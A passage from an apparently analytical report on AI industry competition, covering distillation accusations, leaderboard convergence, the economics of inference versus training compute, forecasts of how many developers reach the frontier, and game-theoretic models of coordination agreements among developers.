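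American companies forbid rivals to distill their models, but there is growing evidence that it happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million conversations in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

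In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations, naming six Chinese companies and describing distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

The evidence is stronger on how much the companies copied than on how much the copying helped them. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. Some details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3,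 so unless Moonshot had earlier access, the data probably affected only the last stages of training.

Leaders can make copying harder. The agencies advise them to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and Epoch AI points out that leaders could keep their best models for themselves or selected customers. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a follower that saves on data by copying and then undercuts the leader's price. The leader can discourage this by threatening to distil its own model into a cheaper one. That could protect the leader's revenue but would leave less room for followers.

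### Whether developers are converging

Followers seem to be catching up in Arena's ratings. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the top also rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink only because leaders released more models.

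Developers also tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as coding, its next release gained 4.8 points more. The gap may not close, though, because the rival may improve in the meantime. Developers also kept some distinct strengths. Google's and Meta's models, for instance, were relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at coding and mathematics.

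The lag in months did not shrink in the same way. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Many of Arena's questions are too easy to separate strong models, so it behaves much like a test with a maximum score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* predicts convergence on that kind of measure. The choice of measure also affects forecasts. When scaling01 extended the trends of mid-2026, the projection was that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch AI's index.

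Usage data from Raman and colleagues are better evidence that customers have real alternatives. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, to calculate how many equal-sized developers would produce the observed concentration of use. That number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and most people who use Claude probably don't go through it.

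### Whether followers could lead if the leaders stopped

If the leaders stopped improving their models but kept selling them, followers could keep learning from those models until they caught up. This can take longer than the usual measure of lag, which is the time since the leader had the follower's current ability. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after its April launch. Moonshot may have taken about seven months. By early November, its Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 had rated Fable 5 about equal to Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

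To go further, a follower would need new methods or more compute of its own. In Greenblatt's model, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' research compute would find better methods at about a third of their rate. If the leaders stopped training, Moonshot or Z.ai could take the lead, but the frontier would probably advance more slowly until the new leader obtained more chips. The former leaders might have chips to rent out, although American export controls could keep Chinese developers from using them.

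Followers with plenty of compute would be less constrained. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's laboratory has nearly as much compute as Anthropic, and Amazon could draw on its own data centres. If only Anthropic and OpenAI stopped, Google could take the lead with its next release, so how long they could pause without losing the lead would depend on whether Google joined them.

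## If spending shifts from training to running models

A developer behind the leaders that can't afford a bigger training run can still improve its answers by running its existing model for longer on each question. Leaders do this too, and since late 2024 many of the gains that used to come from larger pretraining runs have come from extra inference. Whether this lets more developers compete depends on how they use the extra compute. The cost of answering customers' questions rises with sales, so a developer with few customers has a small bill, but extra compute used during training adds to the fixed costs a developer must cover regardless of sales.

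### Why running a model for longer helps

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford University, compared a model to an employee. Pretraining is like sending the employee through school and university, and extra inference is like giving them more time for the job. A model that has to answer at once writes a client's report in one go. With ten times the compute, it can write a draft, criticise it, reorganise it and show the client only the final version.

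Extra time helps most on tasks that also take people a long time, and on problems where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. One simple method is to attempt a problem many times and keep an answer that passes the check. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives a formula that often fits the share of problems a model solves within k attempts:

log(share solved) ≈ a·k^b

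Both a and b are negative constants. If a model solved 20% of problems at the first attempt and b were −0.3, it would solve 45% within ten attempts, 67% within a hundred, 82% within a thousand and 90% within ten thousand. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before, and the later steps add much less.

Customers can choose how much inference to pay for on each question, so they might spend a thousand times as much on a hard proof as on a simple request. A larger pretrained model, by contrast, costs more to run on every question.

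### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and Ord said the company was really disappointed with it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and soon announced plans to retire it. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, so GPT-5's smaller pretraining run broke from that pattern.

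Ord attributes this to falling returns to pretraining, perhaps because developers were running out of high-quality text. Transformer's article puts more weight on a shortage of chips. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold every year, which no company could manage. Developers had also found that training models to reason gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

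If the shortage was the main cause, pretraining should grow again as new data centres open and the easy gains from reasoning run out. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about half that much compute in total. Amodei said in February 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains, which also suggests that its growth has paused rather than ended, although he has an interest in investors believing this. A pause would free followers from having to match ever larger pretraining runs, but only for a few years.

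### Inference for customers and inside training

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference-at-deployment, the compute a model uses to answer customers, from inference-during-training, the compute a developer uses to run models to produce better ones. Reinforcement learning, which runs the model on many practice problems, is one example of inference-during-training. Developers also have strong models write many proofs, programs or essays, and train the next model on the best of them.

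DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human examples, shows how training a network on the results of search can turn a running cost into a fixed cost. Its neural network could pick a move after evaluating the position once, but it played much better when the program called it thousands of times to search through possible continuations. DeepMind had the program play 25,000 games with this search and trained the network to predict the results. It then repeated the process with the improved network.

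After 40 days and 29 million games, the program with search had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network without search reached 3,055, which is professional level. DeepMind had used computation on search during training, and this produced a strong player that needed very little computation to run.

If the same method worked for language models, a developer could pay once for long reasoning and then sell quick answers of the same quality. Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use it successfully for language models. The process might stall early or need a larger model each round.

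His October report revises Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from February, and softens several of its claims. In February he argued that more inference-at-deployment would reduce the importance of open-weight models and threaten to break legal rules based on training compute, but in October he wrote that it would "somewhat" reduce the importance of open weights and would complicate the rules. He had added that the most capable models would probably still be those that used a lot of compute. He was cautious about the number of companies in both versions, writing only that the shift would "perhaps" make room for smaller ones.

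### Where the compute went in 2025 and 2026

Company accounts don't show a general shift in compute from research to serving customers. OpenAI's compute went mostly to research and development in 2024 but was split roughly evenly between that and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's seems to have moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion (40% of the total) on inference for customers, figures Epoch AI derived from press reports of the company's projections and profit margin. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it served customers. If the rest all went to research and development, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in six months, more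 than in all of 2025.

AI companies spend much of their research budgets on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares companies' research spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 and, in roughly the following year, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never released.

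Some of that remainder is inference, but the published figures don't show how much. The same chips can do training or inference, so outsiders depend on what companies disclose. Still, the figures suggest that much of the growth in inference has come from research and training, at least at Anthropic.

### What the shift does to average cost

A simple formula shows why this matters for competition. If a developer spends F on building a model, sells q tasks a year and pays m to run each one, then

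average cost per task = F/q + m

Suppose a leader sells 10 billion tasks a year and an entrant sells 1 billion. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Main use of compute | Fixed cost (F) | Running cost per task (m) | Leader's average cost | Entrant's average cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $5 billion | $0.10 | $0.60 | $5.10 | 8.5 |
| Serving customers | $1 billion | $1.00 | $1.10 | $2.00 | 1.8 |
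| Inference inside training | $10 billion | $0.10 | $1.10 | $10.10 | 9.2 |

The leader's average cost is the same in the last two rows, but the entrant pays five times as much in the last row as in the row above. Inference for customers therefore lowers the barrier to building a model, while inference used in training restores it.

The ratio can be misleading because it falls when running costs rise, even if the entrant's disadvantage in dollars stays the same. That disadvantage depends only on the fixed cost, and it is $4.50 per task in the first row and $0.90 in the second. If developers kept spending $5 billion on training and their running costs rose to $1.00 per task, the ratio would fall to 4, but the entrant's disadvantage would still be $4.50 per task. Longer answers therefore make entry easier only if developers spend less on training.

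In the Cournot model, cutting the yearly fixed cost from $10 billion to $2 billion would let a $200 billion market support ten developers instead of four. Sutton's ceiling on the number of firms could also disappear. The ceiling arises because firms buy quality with spending that doesn't depend on sales. If they paid for quality on each task instead, a small firm could match a large one's quality without first spending billions.

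Small developers also have more reason to choose this route. Ord approximates the compute a model uses over its lifetime, leaving out post-training, as

C ≈ N·D + d·N·I

N is the number of parameters in the model, D the number of tokens in its training data, d the number of answers it gives and I the number of tokens per answer. His rough values for a model like GPT-4 are N = 10^12, D = 10^13 and I = 1,000, so serving overtakes pretraining after 10 billion answers.

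A developer could improve its model by doing ten times as much pretraining. The larger run would usually produce a model with 3.2 times as many parameters, so each answer would cost 3.2 times as much. By a rule of thumb in Ord's February essay, the developer could instead get the same improvement by making each answer about 27 times as long.

| Developer | Total compute with a larger pretraining run | Total compute with longer answers |
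|---|---|---|
| Follower, 1 billion answers | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Leader, 100 billion answers | 4.2 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

The follower saves almost two thirds of its compute by running its model for longer, while the leader saves more than four fifths by training a larger one. If each does so, the follower uses about 9 times as much compute per answer as the leader, compared with 25 times if it had to pretrain the larger model. But most of the follower's compute goes to running the model. Each additional answer costs it 8.5 times as much as it costs the leader, so the follower would lose a price war. It could still sell to customers who need few answers and care more about quality than price.

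### Why serving can favour large developers

A developer needs chips before it can sell long answers. If each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Efficiency gains help. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. But a small developer must still bid for scarce chips against companies with long contracts.

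Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic had committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". It is therefore arranging its own data centres through partners, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. It also spent years building software that divides work among four kinds of chips from different suppliers. A developer with a tenth of Anthropic's sales could hardly afford either precaution.

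An entrant can avoid some of these costs by letting a cloud company run its model. Inference doesn't need one enormous site, so the cloud company can use chips in several places. But the entrant has to share the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from sales of this kind and did not pay for the compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. On those terms, the entrant in the second row of the average-cost table would get $400 million from a billion tasks sold at $2.00 each, which is less than the $1 billion its model cost to build.

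The best answers also go to whoever can pay most for each question. OpenAI has charged ten times its usual subscription price for the version of its models that uses the most inference. In one well-known test, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord said his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. A small developer could use such methods to score high enough on a test to rank among the leaders, but it would compete with them in the market only if customers were willing to pay for answers that long.

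Open-weight models help followers less when running costs are high, because a company that downloads a model avoids the fixed cost but still has to pay to run it. Downloading would cut the entrant's cost per task from $5.10 to $0.10 in the first row of the average-cost table, a saving of 98%, and from $2.00 to $1.00 in the second, a saving of 50%. A 50% saving is still large, which fits Ord's later view that open weights become only somewhat less important.

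### How quickly the returns diminish

Extra inference can make up for a small disadvantage in training, but probably not for a large one. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. The gains often stop after inference has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold, though developers keep finding ways to extend them. OpenAI's o3, for example, could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

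Extra inference has limited benefits even on measures that have no ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports that it has brought sharply diminishing returns on the length of task a model can complete. In several board games, Elo ratings also level off as programs get more time to search. A follower with a weaker model may therefore be unable to match the leader on long projects at any price. The leader can also run its own model for longer, so the follower narrows the gap only when the leader's gains have levelled off or the leader lacks the chips.

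Reinforcement learning brings diminishing returns as well, but it is less clear when they set in. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the share of problems the model solves before this training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, and Cmid is the compute that brings the model halfway from R0 to A. B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 80% and B is 1. With a tenth of Cmid it would solve 25% of problems, with Cmid 50%, with ten times Cmid 75%, and with a hundred times Cmid 79%. The last tenfold increase in compute adds less than a fifth as much as the one before it.

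*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late, with far more compute than most training runs have available. Before that, a simpler formula fits well, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. For mathematics, forecasts from this formula were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit it, but they were less reliable for coding and planning. A developer may thus have to decide whether to increase its budget tenfold without knowing whether it is close to the plateau.

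xAI took such a gamble with Grok 4. It reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but Ord thought performance had not improved much, and he suggested that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient for frontier models. Transformer reported a different suspicion, that xAI had relied on brute force and lacked the better methods its rivals had developed. One model can't settle this.

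If methods were the problem, small developers have a further disadvantage. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, methods that look better with little compute can turn out worse with a lot. The paper's curves let researchers predict the results of some large runs from their early stages, which should make such mistakes cheaper to avoid. But a leader can still test its methods at sizes that a follower can't afford.

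### When the number of developers rises or falls

The number of leaders could rise if training budgets stopped growing while customers kept paying for longer answers. Developers would need enough chips to serve those customers, and the gains from extra inference would have to continue long enough to offset differences in training. Falling inference prices would work against this. The cost of inference at a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the $1.00 running cost in the second row would be 11 cents a year later. With the same fixed cost and sales, the entrant's average cost would rise from 1.8 to 5.3 times the leader's. The barrier would stay low only if customers used the savings to buy even longer answers.

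The number of frontier developers is more likely to fall if developers keep using inference to train models. Reinforcement learning and generated data would raise the fixed cost, and methods like AlphaGo Zero's would let the largest developers sell strong answers at low prices. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 look more like this case.

Followers might avoid much of that cost by copying. If a leader spent $10 billion on research and training, and only a tenth went on the final run, an entrant that already knew the recipe might need only $1 billion. If the entrant had a tenth of the leader's sales and the same running cost per task, its average cost would be $1.10 per task, the same as the leader's. Denain and Wu found only weak evidence that followers save this much. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research compute to final runs than OpenAI did, as expected if it skipped experiments,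 but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

Copying also takes time, so it would mainly add developers a few months behind, and they would still need chips to serve their customers.

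## Forecasts of how many models and developers reach the frontier

Two detailed projections estimate how many models, rather than how many developers, might reach the frontier. Kumar and Manning published theirs in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) followed in May. Both rank models by training compute. Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, especially now that developers gain so much from inference, but it allows comparisons with many years of past models.

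### Kumar and Manning's projection

Kumar and Manning start from the total supply of compute, which they assume grows 4.1-fold a year. They divide it between training and other uses, then spread the training compute over models of different sizes. In an invented example, if developers used 10^28 FLOP for training in one year, and 30% of it went to runs averaging 3 × 10^26 FLOP, there would be ten such runs.

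Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the 90% interval is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. The totals climb quickly because the thresholds are fixed while budgets grow and chips improve.

Counting only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date gives a steady median forecast of 14 to 16 models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The cutoff rises with the largest run, so extra compute doesn't by itself put more models above it.

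That number depends instead on what Kumar and Manning call the largest model share, the fraction of all training compute that goes into the single largest run. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can carry out a run that large. If it is 5%, twenty could. The limit is much looser for runs a tenth as large. With a share s, the number of runs within a factor of ten of the largest, including the largest itself, is at most

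1 + 10(1 − s)/s

which gives 11 at a share of 50% and 191 at 5%. In Epoch AI's median scenario, total training compute is about five times the largest run, so the share is 20%. Five developers could then match the leader, or 41 runs could come within a factor of ten.

The supply of chips is unlikely to limit the number of leading developers to a few. OpenAI used about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly half of it for research and development. In 2024, final training runs took about 10% of its research and development compute. If that share was the same at the end of 2025, its final runs used about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. In principle, there was enough compute for nearly two hundred developers to use that much, but few could have paid for it, or for the experiments behind the final runs, from sales revenue.

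### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and works down to smaller ones. The size of the largest run depends on how much a developer spends on chips, how much computing each dollar buys and how long training lasts. In early 2025 the largest clusters cost about $3 billion, which buys 83,000 H100 chips at $36,000 each, including servers and networking. Running for 100 days at 40% of a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, these chips would perform 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The price and the 40% are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

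In the median scenario, spending on the largest cluster initially triples each year, computing power per dollar rises 1.3-fold and training runs get about 13% longer. Together, these increase training compute about 4.4-fold a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6-fold.

Epoch AI then places other models below the largest one, based on the distribution of training compute between 2010 and 2024. It adjusts this distribution to match an assumed number of models near the top, defined as those with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It then assumes a total number of models, samples that many from the distribution, and counts those above each threshold. The total includes only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, and counts all versions built on one training run as one model.

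| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The two projections of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP are fairly close. Epoch AI's median reaches 80 by 2028, perhaps a year before Kumar and Manning's does. Epoch AI expects fewer models near the frontier, however. Its median count grows by 11% a year to 11 in 2030, which implies about nine in 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16.

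By 2030, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will be a poor measure of competition among the leading developers. Epoch AI tested how sensitive its forecast of that number is to each assumption. At first the forecast depends heavily on how many models use nearly as much compute as the largest run, but by 2030 this hardly matters, because a run of 10^26 FLOP will be about average.

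### Why the slow scenario has so few models near the top

In the conservative scenario, AI progress is disappointing, companies finish the clusters they are already building, and investment then stops growing. Only one or two developers keep spending at that level. This outcome seems to contradict the convergence model of Gundlach and colleagues, in which followers approach the leader in capability as the returns to compute diminish.

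But Epoch AI assumed the small number of developers rather than deriving it from the slowdown. It used three models because that is the historical median, and combined this with low investment to get the lowest plausible count. In a note, it says the combination "isn't necessarily likely".

The scenario's figures suggest that more developers could take part. A developer using the same chips for the same length of run needs a cluster a tenth the size of the leader's to count as near the top. That would cost $3 billion in the conservative scenario, $20 billion in the median one and $100 billion in the aggressive one. Entry is therefore cheapest in the conservative scenario, where Epoch AI assumes the fewest entrants. Investors who expected trillions in revenue might well pay for dozens of $100 billion clusters, which would explain the aggressive case. In the conservative case, Amazon or Meta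 could easily afford $3 billion, so they would stay out only if they decided that another large model wasn't worth it. That could happen in a long bust, or if models became a commodity and their price no longer covered the cost of training.

Both views could also be right, because one concerns compute and the other capability. If returns to scale are weak, a developer can nearly match the leader's test scores with much less than a tenth of the leader's compute. There might then be three models close to the largest training run in compute, but a dozen developers with nearly equal scores.

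### The forecasts against the data for 2026

Spending has exceeded the forecasts. If the largest cluster cost $3 billion at the start of 2025 and tripled in cost each year, it would cost $27 billion at the start of 2027. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has already cost $35 billion. That figure includes more than chips, and Anthropic may not use the whole site for a single run. Even so, it exceeds the level at which investment stops in 2030 under the conservative scenario.

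Power has also been less of a limit than Epoch AI expected. Epoch cut the median cluster for 2030 from $300 billion to $200 billion because it thought AI data centres worldwide would have only about 100 gigawatts. According to Dylan Patel's figures, they will have that much by the end of 2027.

The largest known training run, however, is far below the trend. Growth of 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3 would have produced a run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but the largest in Epoch AI's records at that point was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, a tenth as much. Some outside guesses put the biggest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27, also well below the trend. Developers have enough chips for a larger run, since New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which could perform 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days on the same assumptions as before. Either developers have carried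 out larger runs without disclosing them, or they have used the chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers instead.

This uncertainty makes it impossible to say whether Epoch AI's best-known forecast is on track. It projected ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across the scenarios. In mid-2025 Epoch AI had estimates above 10^26 for only two models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Reaching ten would have taken eight more models, or fewer than two from each of the five largest developers. Reaching 30 would have taken 28 more in about eighteen months, or between five and six from each, which seems like a lot because many releases are new versions of an existing base model and don't count.

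Epoch AI often has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the estimate is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold, but the model is usually described as using ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be 2.1 × 10^26.

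The method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, as most leading models now do, because extra inference raises their scores. In its wider database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "speculative" if the true figure could be up to 30 times larger or smaller. The true figure behind a speculative estimate of 10^26 could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

Kumar and Manning's assumption that the supply of compute grows 4.1-fold a year looks too high for the coming years. If growth in the world's total compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for chip sales, then after three years there would be less than a quarter as much compute as they assume. Fewer models would then pass 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but the number of models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest would not necessarily fall, because the largest training run would probably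 be smaller too.

The forecast's lower bound of 103 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 still looks reachable. Epoch AI had identified 33 such models by mid-2025, most of them released in the 27 months after GPT-4, a pace of about 15 a year. Reaching 103 would require 20 new models a year, and reaching the median forecast of 165 would require 38.

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024, and missed by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. An error of five is small compared with a total of 235, but large compared with a yearly count of three or eleven models near the top. The test extended the past trend in training compute directly, so it didn't check the assumptions about investment.

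### From models to developers

One developer can train several large models, so there are always at least as many models as developers. OpenAI accounts for eight of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, Google for six and Anthropic for five. The other 14 come from nine developers. The average across all twelve developers is 2.75 models.

Each developer has fewer models closer to the frontier. Six of the 33 models had at least a tenth of Grok-3's estimated compute. Anthropic made two of them, and xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta made one each, an average of 1.2 models per developer. The largest training runs are expensive, and a developer's older models fall below the cutoff as it rises.

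These two ratios give a rough way to convert the forecasts.

| Forecast | Models a year near the largest run | Developers at 2.75 models each | Developers at 1.2 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, conservative, 2030 | 3 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Epoch AI, median, 2030 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Kumar and Manning, median, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 5–6 | 12–13 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive, 2030 | 56 | 20 | 47 |

The lower ratio comes from models near the top, but it describes 2024 and early 2025, when few developers had trained more than one model at that scale. A company spending tens of billions of dollars annually on compute may well train two or three large new models a year, which would bring the ratio closer to 2.75. The median forecasts would then mean four to six developers, not far from Amodei's "three, maybe four". Twenty or more developers would be hard to explain given the fixed costs, unless governments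 or parent companies paid for most of them.

The conversion also depends on estimates that are least reliable near the cutoff. Three of the six models are within 15% of it, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI made its estimate. If the true compute of every model except Grok-3 were 2.2 times higher than estimated, 16 models from eight developers would qualify. If it were 2.2 times lower, only two models from two developers would. Errors that large in the same direction are unlikely, but the range shows that a precise count is unreliable.

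Missing data affect the number of developers less than the number of models. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight come from OpenAI or Google, which each already have another model near the top, so including them could raise the number of models to as many as 14 but would leave the number of developers at five. The count would still miss a developer whose only large model has no estimate.

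Even a perfect count would not identify the developers with the most capable models. At Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 10.5 months behind, so the developers within a factor of ten are roughly those within a year of the leaders. The count can also exclude strong followers that use compute unusually well or learn from the leaders' models, such as DeepSeek, which has no model among the 33.

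### Forecasts of the number of developers

Few people have forecast the number of frontier developers directly. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In April 2023, a related market on Manifold, a play-money betting site, listed four frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. It listed Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as the labs that could join them with about ten times more training compute.

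By November 2025, Metaculus estimated that there would be six developers at the end of the year, and Manifold's estimate was 6.5 a month later. Epoch AI's list from that summer suggests that five developers were within a factor of ten of the largest training run, so the forecasts were at least reasonable. They were more accurate than anyone's predictions of which developers would be included. Of the four potential entrants, only Meta was among the five, and xAI, which Manifold had not mentioned, had the largest run.

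Forecasters also did well on a simpler question. Users put the chance of a yes at 83% on *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and the answer turned out to be yes by May 2024. However, one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill.

Investors have made similar counts. Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm, named five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Sequoia has a stake in the outcome because it has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. It has also backed at least five smaller developers, according to tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation*. As tmychow points out, an investor might back many developers because it expects several to prosper, or because it doesn't know which one will win. The number of developers that investors back is therefore a weak forecast of how many will succeed.

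Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many new labs will join the leaders within two years of their founding. In late 2025, users gave a 59% chance to two or more. In 2026 that fell to 50%, with a 33% chance of two or three and a 12% chance of four or five. One broad definition written for forecasts of this kind counts any developer that has, in the past two years, carried out a training run with at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest ever. If forecasters had that definition in mind, they saw even odds in 2026 that at most one newcomer would reach a hundredth of the leader's compute that quickly.

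## What the number of developers means for coordination agreements

The median forecasts put between four and thirteen developers near the frontier in training compute. An agreement to limit AI development would be much harder to reach and maintain with thirteen developers than with four, because each additional developer might refuse to sign, or sign and then break the agreement, which would give the others a reason to break it too.

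### Why larger groups find agreements harder to keep

Economists usually explain this with a repeated game of price competition. Suppose N equal firms agree to charge a high price, so that each earns 1/N of the total profit in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one period. Its rivals then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ be the value a firm places today on a dollar it will earn next period. Measured in periods of total profit, keeping the agreement is worth

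(1/N) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(N(1 − δ))

and breaking it is worth 1. Firms therefore keep the agreement only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two firms have to value next period's dollar at 50 cents or more, three firms at 67 cents and ten firms at 90 cents.

A period here is the time the other developers need to notice a breach and respond. If developers value a dollar of next year's profit at 50 cents, an agreement among three of them can last if a period is no longer than seven months. With ten developers, the limit is about eight weeks.

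When firms have unequal shares of the profit, each will keep to the agreement only if it values a dollar next period at no less than 1 minus its own share. A developer with 5% of the profit would have to value that dollar at 95 cents or more today (δ ≥ 0.95). Small developers therefore have the strongest reason to cheat, because they have the least to lose if the agreement ends.

An agreement to develop AI more slowly, or to take costly precautions, has a similar structure. Each developer gives up some profit as long as the others do, and if one cheats they all go back to racing. But a rival can match a price cut the next day, whereas a developer that secretly trains a better model may stay ahead for a long time. Suppose the cheat keeps a share s of the total profit in every later period. The condition becomes

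δ ≥ (1 − 1/N)/(1 − s)

With three developers and a lasting share of 20%, δ must be at least 0.83 for the agreement to hold. If the lasting share is a third, the agreement fails however patient the developers are. With ten developers, a lasting share of a tenth is enough to make it fail.

### A race in which teams can skip precautions

The price game also has no disasters in it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can go faster by being less careful. Each of n teams gets a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or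 how much a team minds losing.

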